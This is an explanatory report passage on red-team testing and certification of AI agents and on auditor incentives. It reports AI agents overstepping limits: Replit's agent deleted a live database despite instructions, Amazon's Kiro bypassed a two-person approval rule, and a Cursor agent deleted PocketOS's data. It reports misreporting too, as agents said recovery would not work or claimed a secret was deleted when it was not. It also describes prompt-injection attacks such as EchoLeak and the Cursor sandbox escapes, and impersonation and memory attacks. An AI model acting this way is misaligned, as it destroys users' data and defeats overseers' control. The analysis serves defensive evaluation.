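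Automated attackers further reduce the skill a thief needs. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents in model fees, so that 320 attempts at a scenario cost $32. At the 34% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon, a thief would spend at most about $94 for each scenario broken, less than one $200 refund. The success rate against a shop with safeguards should be lower, but the thief could reuse a successful attack. Limits on each customer's account would not stop the thief from practicing on a different shop's agent.

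A certifier can reasonably run both a library of known attacks and an adaptive test, and report the results separately. The library supports claims only about known attacks, so a claim about determined attackers needs an adaptive test. The adaptive result means little unless the report also states the attackers' budget, including their time and tools.

### What a certificate should state about effort

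The certificate should include more than the number of attempts, because the Google DeepMind results show that 150 attempts by one model can be a much harder test than 150 by another. It should name any model that wrote attacks and describe the experience of the people involved, how much time they had, and whether they could revise an attack after seeing the agent's reply. It should also include what they knew, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the scores that its filters produced.

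Results at several limits on the number of attempts are more useful than one overall rate. Laboratories already publish such figures. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gave results from campaigns of 200 attempts. In its criteria for suppliers of red teaming, OWASP also favours repeated attempts, because many models behave differently from one session to the next. Help Net Security reports that OWASP warns against scores that nobody can reproduce and expects a person to verify serious findings.

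For the refund agent, a statement of effort might read as follows (the details are invented):

Testers first ran 2,400 attacks from a library dated June 2026, and none succeeded. They then wrote 40 new scenarios. For each one, two people with at least three years' experience made up to 300 attempts using an automated attacker built on a named model released in July 2026. They knew the agent's tools and refund limits but not its written instructions. They saw every reply and could reuse what they had learned in earlier scenarios. They obtained a forbidden refund in one scenario within 10 attempts, in three within 100 and in five within 300. After the seller made repairs, the same team attacked again with new wording and the same limit of 300 attempts per scenario, and succeeded in one scenario.

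The retailer can compare the number of attempts allowed in the test with the number a real attacker could make. Before the repairs, the attackers broke 2.5% of the new scenarios within 10 attempts and 12.5% within 300. A shop that reliably blocks customers after a few suspicious requests might care most about the 10-attempt figure, if thieves can't practise elsewhere. If anyone can buy the same agent and attack a private copy, the 300-attempt figure is the better guide, and even 300 attempts may be too few.

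A test result can also become outdated as attacking models improve. If a much stronger model comes out in October, the July result is still an accurate record of what the testers did, but thieves may already have a better attacker than the testers had. The seller could repeat the adaptive test with the new model before the next quarterly round. This should cost less than the original test because the scenarios, rules and budget already exist.

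## Failures in products already in use

A red team has to decide what might go wrong before it starts testing, and a clean result can't show that the team looked in the right places. Failures in products that customers already use are a partial check on that decision. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of harmful events and disclosed weaknesses involving AI agents. Only five of the 285 records from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from real attacks and accidents.

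In 92 of the records, nobody attacked the agent. Real harm still occurred in 87 of these, nearly half of the registry's 184 harmful records. Kumar and colleagues compared this with InjecAgent, a public prompt-injection test. All 1,054 of its cases begin with an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces. A red team that only simulated attacks could therefore miss much of the damage that agents are known to have caused. The registry contains only incidents that became public, so it can't establish what share of all damage occurs without an attacker.

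### Attacks that got past several safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the worker one email. The worker only had to ask Copilot a question as usual.

The attack, known as EchoLeak, worked because several protections failed in turn. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), a filter for planted instructions missed the ones in the email, and a second filter left an outgoing link in Copilot's answer. The worker's software then opened the link automatically, through a Microsoft service that its security rules allowed. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. A tester with access only to the model could have seen it follow the email's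 instructions, but could not have determined whether any data would leave the company.

Researchers have also found several ways past the protections in Cursor. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) describes two flaws that let an ordinary-looking prompt escape the sandbox and run any command on a developer's computer. Cursor fixed both in version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026.

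An earlier flaw depended on the customer's settings. *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says that in Allowlist mode, some commands could run without approval even if they weren't on the list. A team that tested only a different mode would have missed the flaw. Cursor, which now recommends Allowlist mode for strict control, fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

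These repairs came before Cursor's AIUC-1 certificate, as far as public records show. Cursor's security page did not yet mention the certificate on 16 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The flaws are therefore not evidence that the certification tests missed anything.

Companies can also disagree about whether an attack has exposed a flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the security company Wiz used disguised file links to make six coding assistants change files outside the project. Some asked for approval without showing which file they would actually change. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the problem high-severity or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although it added a warning. The refund agent's acceptance criteria would need to cover a similar case, in which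 a supervisor approves a refund after the agent shows the wrong customer's name.

### Damage with no attacker

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a company founder named Lemkin, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. SaaStr, Lemkin's site, says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

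Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery system and adding a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. The separation is the most useful of these for a tester because it protects live data even if the model ignores an instruction.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar failure in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had found an access token that PocketOS did not realise could be used for this. The Verge advises caution about the details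 because some come from the agent's own explanation. It also reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

Too much access also contributed to an outage at Amazon in 2025. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

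Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found that all 12 occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked mostly alone. They argue that what users can see, stop or undo depends on both the model and how a company sets up the agent. *The CASE Framework* (2026) also found that failures rarely have one cause. It divided agent systems into four layers, and 51 of the 62 incidents it examined involved more than one layer.

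Cursor's certification tests covered dangerous commands and data deletion, according to Moras. This coverage is relevant to the PocketOS failure, which happened before the certificate. But the testers could only see what the agent did with the credentials in their own set-up, and PocketOS had left a far more powerful credential within the agent's reach.

### Failures outside the agent

Lovable had a serious data exposure about three months before it announced its certificate. In *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), the company explains that a change to its servers let any logged-in user with a public project's link read that project's source code and chat history. The exposure lasted from 3 February to 20 April 2026 and did not affect private projects.

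Researchers reported the problem from 22 February onwards. The outside team that screened the reports closed them because Lovable's instructions still described the access as intentional. Lovable fixed the fault within two hours of a researcher going public. The delay came from how reports were handled, which a red team attacking the agent would not have tested.

Cursor's main security incident happened after it received its certificate. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* of 13 November 2026, an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for it, and used the key to copy records of coding sessions. A few of the records contained login credentials, which gave access to some of Cursor's business tools and archived source code.

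On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor's *Security notice* says errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights blocked parts of the attack on most machines, but the extension could still send out information about the computer. Cursor removed the extension, replaced its own credentials and cut off the supplier's access to its data.

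The breach is little evidence of how Cursor's agent behaves under attack, because the agent played no part in it. It is more relevant to Cursor's ISO certifications and SOC 2 report, which cover suppliers and access more directly. One breach doesn't show that those were worthless either, but a buyer shouldn't treat any of them as a guarantee that customers' machines are safe.

Two further flaws became public around the time of the certificate, and neither depended on a model making a mistake. In one, opening a project in Cursor on Windows could run a program that a stranger had planted in the project's folder. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) found that the flaw was still unpatched in mid-July, seven months after the security company Mindgard had reported it.

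The other flaw was in Cursor's command-line tool, which could run a project's commands before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Cursor corrected the order three days after receiving the report in July, but the commands still ran outside the sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Moras doesn't mention the command-line tool among the surfaces tested, so the certificate may not have covered it.

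### Whether a red team would have met these failures

The last column of the table is inference. It assumes that a competent team spent a few weeks attacking the whole product in a representative configuration.

| Case | What failed | Harm and repair | Would the team have met it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, found January 2025 | Model, two filters and ordinary software | No known victims; Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 | Possibly, if the team could send outside email and adapt its attacks to the filters |
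| Replit, July 2025 | Model and access to live data | Deleted database, later recovered; Replit separated live data | Probably, if the team gave the agent long, ordinary jobs as well as attacks |
| Cursor's two sandbox flaws, fixed April 2026, before the certificate | Sandbox software, reached through the model | The published account describes a risk, not a victim; fixed in version 3.0 | Possibly, if the team included people who look for flaws in software |
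| PocketOS, April 2026, before Cursor's certificate | Model, customer's credentials and cloud provider's permissions | 30-hour outage; data later recovered | The behaviour perhaps, but probably not the damage, which depended on the customer's systems |
| Lovable's exposed projects, February to April 2026, before its certificate | Ordinary software and handling of reports | Code and chats open to other users; fixed in April | Unlikely, although a basic test of user permissions should have found it |
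| Cursor breach, October 2026, after its certificate | A supplier's key and stored credentials | Stolen data and a malicious extension; Cursor replaced the credentials | No, because the attack did not go through the agent |

These judgments are probably too generous. The test that would have caught a failure is easy to imagine once the failure is public, but testers would have had to think of that test among hundreds of other possibilities. They could also have tested at the wrong time. Lovable's fault appeared on 3 February, so a test on 2 February would have missed it, and the next quarterly test could have come after the repair.

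The cases suggest some easy additions to a test. Testers could ask the refund agent to clear a backlog of 500 genuine returns, with no thief involved, and check every payment afterwards. They could also leave a payment key with no refund limit in a file that the agent reads, to see whether it uses that key when its own is rejected. Any retailer might make that mistake, so a test configuration without it would be tidier than many real ones.

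### Two weeks with live agents

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a study that fell between a scripted test and ordinary use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that had their own email accounts, lasting memory, access to Discord, and the ability to run commands on a computer. The agents used the OpenClaw software with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, but twenty researchers could talk to the agents over two weeks and try to make them misbehave.

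The researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine unrelated ones. It also said it had deleted a secret when it had only disabled its own access to the mailbox, which still contained the message. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it.

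Many attacks failed. One agent resisted more than 14 varied attempts to override its rules with tricks such as fake system commands, and another refused to alter stored emails. Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt or try to estimate a failure rate.

Some of the results would have been hard to get from short scripted conversations. In one experiment, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other. A ten-minute test would have shown a pleasant conversation about coordination, but the exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time the agents used about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and set up a recurring task that nobody had asked for.

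Other attacks exploited what an agent remembered or failed to remember. A researcher persuaded one agent to save a link to a shared set of rules and later changed the rules. The agent followed the new version, removing people from the Discord server and trying to shut down other agents.

In another case, an impostor copied the display name of an agent's owner, but the agent recognised the impostor because the account number was different. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the same name and deleted its own memory files on request. Several researchers had failed at impersonation before somebody found this method. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a thief who tries the phone line after the web chat refuses them.

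Finding some of these failures may not take two weeks. Testers who already know about them can write a script that changes channel, edits a saved document between conversations and checks for programs still running at the end. The longer study was useful because it gave people time to discover what such a script should contain.

The set-up was also more permissive than most businesses would choose. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions, and scheduled tasks often failed because of faults in OpenClaw. The researchers also upgraded the software partway through. The results are therefore more useful for suggesting tests of an enterprise product than for predicting how it would perform.

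### What incident records can't show

Many failures never reach a public record. Wang and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title in two incident databases. The first had 20 and the second had 16, only six of which were also in the first. If the first database contains about the same share of all such incidents, 37.5%, the total would be about 53, compared with the 30 recorded in the two databases together.

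This estimate is rough because it rests on six incidents that appear in both databases. It also assumes that an incident's appearance in one database is independent of its appearance in the other. Both use press reports, so they probably include many of the same incidents, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. Even that total covers only incidents that somebody made public.

Some companies may not know that their agent has failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined 22 incident reports from an agent system in everyday use. The failures set off no alarms and were discovered hours to months later. A deleted database gets attention within minutes, but a refund agent that paid $3 too much on every return could go unnoticed for as long as those failures did.

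The number of recorded incidents also depends on where researchers look. Of the 336 records in the main group that Kumar and colleagues analysed, 75 came from a single website. Cursor's long list of published flaws could mean that it is unusually weak, that it has many users, or that security researchers find it interesting. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list without knowing how many people use the product and for how long.

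Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. In the main group, 54% of records about fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% of records about systems that ask for approval. This difference is weak evidence for approval steps, because almost all the records in the approval group came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom involve harm whatever the system.

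No public study appears to compare failure rates in certified and uncertified agents. Such a study would need a large sample, because serious failures are probably rare. Suppose 1% of uncertified installations had a serious incident each year and certification halved that to 0.5%. The study would need about 4,700 installations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need to include many sellers, since one fault in a shared product can affect all its customers at once.

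A simple comparison of certified and uncertified sellers could mislead, even with enough data. Sellers that seek certification may already be more careful than others, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. They may also have larger customers and attract more attackers, which would make it look less effective. A fairer test would randomly assign sellers that had applied for certification to start immediately or wait a year, and count incidents in both groups during that year. All the sellers would have to report incidents in the same way, whether or not they were certified yet.

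## Who chooses and pays the tester

Nobody has yet compared incidents at certified and uncertified sellers, so buyers have to judge a certificate partly by the incentives behind it. With AIUC-1, the seller pays for certification and picks its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and is also in the business of insuring the agents it certifies. Zeltser and the security researcher Zack Korman object that this arrangement gives the parties too many reasons to want a pass.

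### The objection from Zeltser and Korman

Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2. Sensiba lists six firms in the AIUC-1 scheme, so a seller that finds one too strict can try another. Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant. That prevents it from auditing its own advice, but it still needs the seller to hire it again.

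According to Zeltser, Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that sellers pay AIUC yearly and decide at the end of each year whether to renew. He also agreed that prices run from five figures to six. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC. At $80,000 per seller, AIUC would lose $400,000 a year by turning away five applicants, each of whom might also have bought insurance.

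AIUC's help with preparing an agent can go well beyond a gap assessment. Its other co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, described hands-on work with a customer that had two or three employees, including putting security measures in place and fixing faults the tests had found. Certifiers of AI management systems work under stricter rules. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from an Indian accreditation body, lets them point out possible improvements during an audit but not recommend specific solutions. AIUC's help probably makes a small company's agent safer, but it also gives AIUC a reason to be satisfied with the result.

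The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit-rating business. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. An agency that gives low ratings may lose the company's business to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices also contributed to the downgrades, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of issuers paying for their ratings.

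AIUC is in a similar position because the seller pays and the buyer relies on the result. However, a bond issuer could choose among several agencies, while only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate. A seller that dislikes its test results can't take the same application to a competitor. This protection would weaken if rival standards for agents appeared, as Mindgard expects in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

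### Who bears the loss

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them "skin in the game". Kvist argues that Moody's lost little directly when its ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear, and the sources disagree about that.

The Next Web reports that the certifying body "also underwrites the risk", and a consultant quoted by Mindgard calls the certifier and the insurer the same entity. Mindgard itself, citing media reports it does not name, says that AIUC has no insurer's licence and that a partner such as Beazley issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard sells red-teaming software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

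The founders' description is closest to Mindgard's. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, and would have no balance sheet of its own for paying claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (February 2026), summarising an interview with Kvist, also reported that traditional insurers hold the risk. Much of the confusion probably comes from the word "underwrite", which can mean assessing and pricing a risk or promising to pay for it. AIUC appears to assess and price the risk, while its partners promise to pay claims.

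A managing general agent can still lose money when claims are high. According to the actuarial firm Milliman, the agent's contract with the insurer often includes a share of the profits or a commission that varies with losses. Dattani said that AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' underwriting result, and that after large losses it would receive much less or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business.

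Suppose AIUC earns $6 million a year from certification, and sellers pay $4 million in insurance premiums. The insurer pays AIUC 15% of the premiums, or $600,000, but only if losses are low. If claims reach $10 million, the insurer pays them, while AIUC loses $600,000, about 9% of its income. With ten times the premiums, AIUC would have $6 million at stake, or half its income. These figures are invented, and public accounts of the arrangement don't give the real ones. The example suggests that AIUC's incentive to keep losses low is weak while certification brings in most of its income, and gets stronger as the insurance business grows.

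Timing weakens it further. AIUC receives a certification fee this year, but a lawsuit over a bad refund policy might take three years to become a claim. Kvist also expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data, so its investors may not recognize early losses as a sign that the tests were too easy.

The insurer that pays the claims may be a better safeguard than AIUC's commission. It has much more to lose from a lax test, and it doesn't need the seller's certification fee. If it examines the red-team results itself and charges more for weaker agents, a buyer could learn more from the premium than from a pass. The retailer could ask the seller whether the insurer saw the full results and whether those results affected the premium.

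### What the insurance covers

ElevenLabs obtained the first policy in February 2026. AIUC's press release says the policy can cover the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving incorrect information. Neither the release nor ElevenLabs' own announcement names the insurer, the maximum payout or the exclusions. TBPN Digest lists financial losses from hallucinations, leaked data and unauthorised advice as insurable risks, and says each company chooses its three to five main risks to insure.

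It is also unclear who is covered automatically. The Next Web says customers who use a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London. ElevenLabs says only that such risks "can now be insured against", and Mindgard describes the insurance as something companies may buy after certification. A retailer would need to see the policy itself to know whether it pays the retailer, the seller or only people who sue them.

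The best public guide to likely exclusions is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report led by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI laboratories. The report advises insurers to exclude risks that could produce many claims at once and that nobody can yet insure, such as failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day.

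This is advice to insurers, and ElevenLabs' policy may not follow it. But if the retailer's policy had such an exclusion, the insurer might refuse to pay for wrongful refunds that began after a model update. That loss wouldn't reduce AIUC's commission either. AIUC's financial incentive to test well applies only to insured losses, and a certified agent can do a lot of uninsured damage, especially if its seller never bought a policy.

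AIUC also benefits when companies worry about uninsured AI risks, though warnings about those risks could still be sound. Trout and colleagues argue that existing policies leave most of these risks unpriced. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Dattani answered that fear of legal liability was holding back large companies' use of AI.

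AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but its statement of interest doesn't mention insurance. AIUC also argued that institutions should be free to use an equivalent method, and that an assessor's independence and conflicts of interest should be transparent. By that standard, AIUC should publish how its commission works. AIUC also warned about relying on a small number of assurance providers, which applies to AIUC-1 because AIUC is its only technical evaluator.

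### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system.

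For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants audited under it also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from hiring better firms.

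The parallel with AIUC-1 is close on payment and choice of auditor but weaker on testing. AIUC runs the attacks itself, so the six audit firms can't compete by offering easier ones. Another difference is that the Gujarat audits were compulsory, so a plant that disliked its assigned auditor couldn't leave the scheme, whereas a seller of AI agents can go without a certificate. An engineer can also remeasure smoke and get roughly the right answer, while two competent red teams may find different weaknesses in the same agent.

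The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants received all of them. Randomly assigning auditors might do little if nobody rechecked their work. The trial does show that outside auditors with professional credentials can produce badly misleading results when the audited company chooses and pays them.

### Privacy seals and payment terminals

Another weakness of voluntary certificates is that the companies most eager to get one may be those with the most to hide. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) examined this by comparing websites with and without TRUSTe's privacy seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites in general. A difference remained when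 Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more thoroughly, did slightly better than average.

A certificate can be a bad sign if careless sellers are more likely to apply for one and too few of them fail the tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sellers are careless, and 60% of the careless sellers apply, compared with 20% of the careful ones. There are then 60 careless applicants and 180 careful ones. If everyone passes, a quarter of certified sellers are careless, compared with a tenth of all sellers. If 80% of the careless applicants fail and all the careful ones pass, 12 of the 192 certified sellers are careless, or about 6%.

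AIUC-1 resembles TRUSTe in that applicants volunteer, pay and receive a badge, but TRUSTe relied heavily on what companies said about themselves, while AIUC attacks the product. The study also observed existing sites rather than assigning seals at random, and a site could send spam without breaking its privacy policy. The study's main lesson for agents is that a badge's worth depends on how many weak applicants the tests keep out or force to improve. Retests also matter. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

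Payment terminals are a closer technical comparison because their certificates concerned resistance to attack. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two terminal models common in British shops. Both had passed security evaluations, and Visa's rules required that defeating a terminal's protection cost at least $25,000. The researchers captured card details and PINs from both with cheap, simple equipment.

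In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Bond and Anderson attribute certification failures largely to incentives. Under the older Orange Book scheme, US government staff evaluated products. Later schemes let manufacturers choose and pay a commercial laboratory, which gave laboratories a reason to be lenient. Banks relied on the certificates, but much of the cost of an insecure payment terminal could fall on shops and cardholders, who had no say in the evaluation and couldn't read the confidential reports.

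The retailer using the refund agent is in much the same position as those shops. The parallel is weaker for AIUC because competing laboratories don't run its attacks and AIUC's commission may fall after losses. Two vulnerable terminals also don't show how often certified products fail. But the laboratories that evaluated the terminals worked within an official evaluation system, so outside approval of a tester isn't enough by itself.

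### Remedies and their status in late 2026

In AI auditing, it is common for the audited company to pay the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself, and the highest is an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the company, with enforceable rights of access. It places most third-party audits of algorithms one grade below the highest because the audited company pays. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published methods for auditing AI systems and found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, though about two-thirds of the methods were only concepts or proposals. AIUC-1 uses outside audit firms and an outside tester, so it is more independent than much of the field.

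The table shows how far each main remedy has reached AIUC-1.

| Remedy | What would change | Status for AIUC-1 in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Somebody other than the seller picks the auditor and tester | Not in place; the seller picks the auditor, and AIUC always tests |
| Central fee | A common fund pays the same amount for a pass or a fail | Not in place; sellers pay |
| Outside accreditation | An independent body checks the certifier and its auditors | Not in place; AIUC accredits the auditors itself |
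| Published results | Anyone can compare attack success rates and open findings | Mostly not in place; some sellers share reports on request |
| Separate testers | One organisation attacks and another decides on the certificate | Partly in place; audit firms are separate, but AIUC tests and issues |

Outside accreditation would be the easiest to add, since outside bodies already accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. One of them, NABCB, bars certifiers from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name. The joint offering with AICPA brings in accountants with their own professional rules, and California's planned register will cover some AI auditors, but under both the seller still chooses the auditor.

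*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public registers of conflicts, limits on other services that auditors sell to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It also cites AEF-1, a standard for evaluating advanced AI that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure would help buyers see a conflict but wouldn't remove it. AIUC is among the funders of AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

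A central fee would address the incentive directly. Kvist made part of the case for it in an interview with Fortune (2025), pointing out that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. Insurers fund one such American body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which usually buys its cars from dealers. A similar body for agents could buy the refund agent as an ordinary shop would and attack it without the seller's help. This would also reduce the seller's influence over which configuration the testers attack. It would be difficult to get insurers or buyers to pay for testing that sellers fund now.

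A certificate can stay credible even when manufacturers pay for it. Trout and colleagues recount how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, AIUC's favourite precedent, in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its certification, and its mark on electrical goods is still widely respected. But electrical products are easier to test than agents, and a fire leaves more obvious evidence than a refund agent that overpays.

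The random recheck is probably the cheapest part of the Gujarat package to copy. Each year, a second team could attack a random 20% of certified agents and send its results to both AIUC and buyers. If AIUC had wrongly passed five agents, the second team would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of testing at least one of them. A tester who knew this would have a reason to test every agent carefully.

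The second team would need different tools as well as a different employer. Suppose each team misses a given weakness 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, perhaps because both use the same AI model to write and grade attacks, both miss it 5.5% of the time. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore treats shared models and software as a separate threat to independence, one that changing who pays the tester would not remove.
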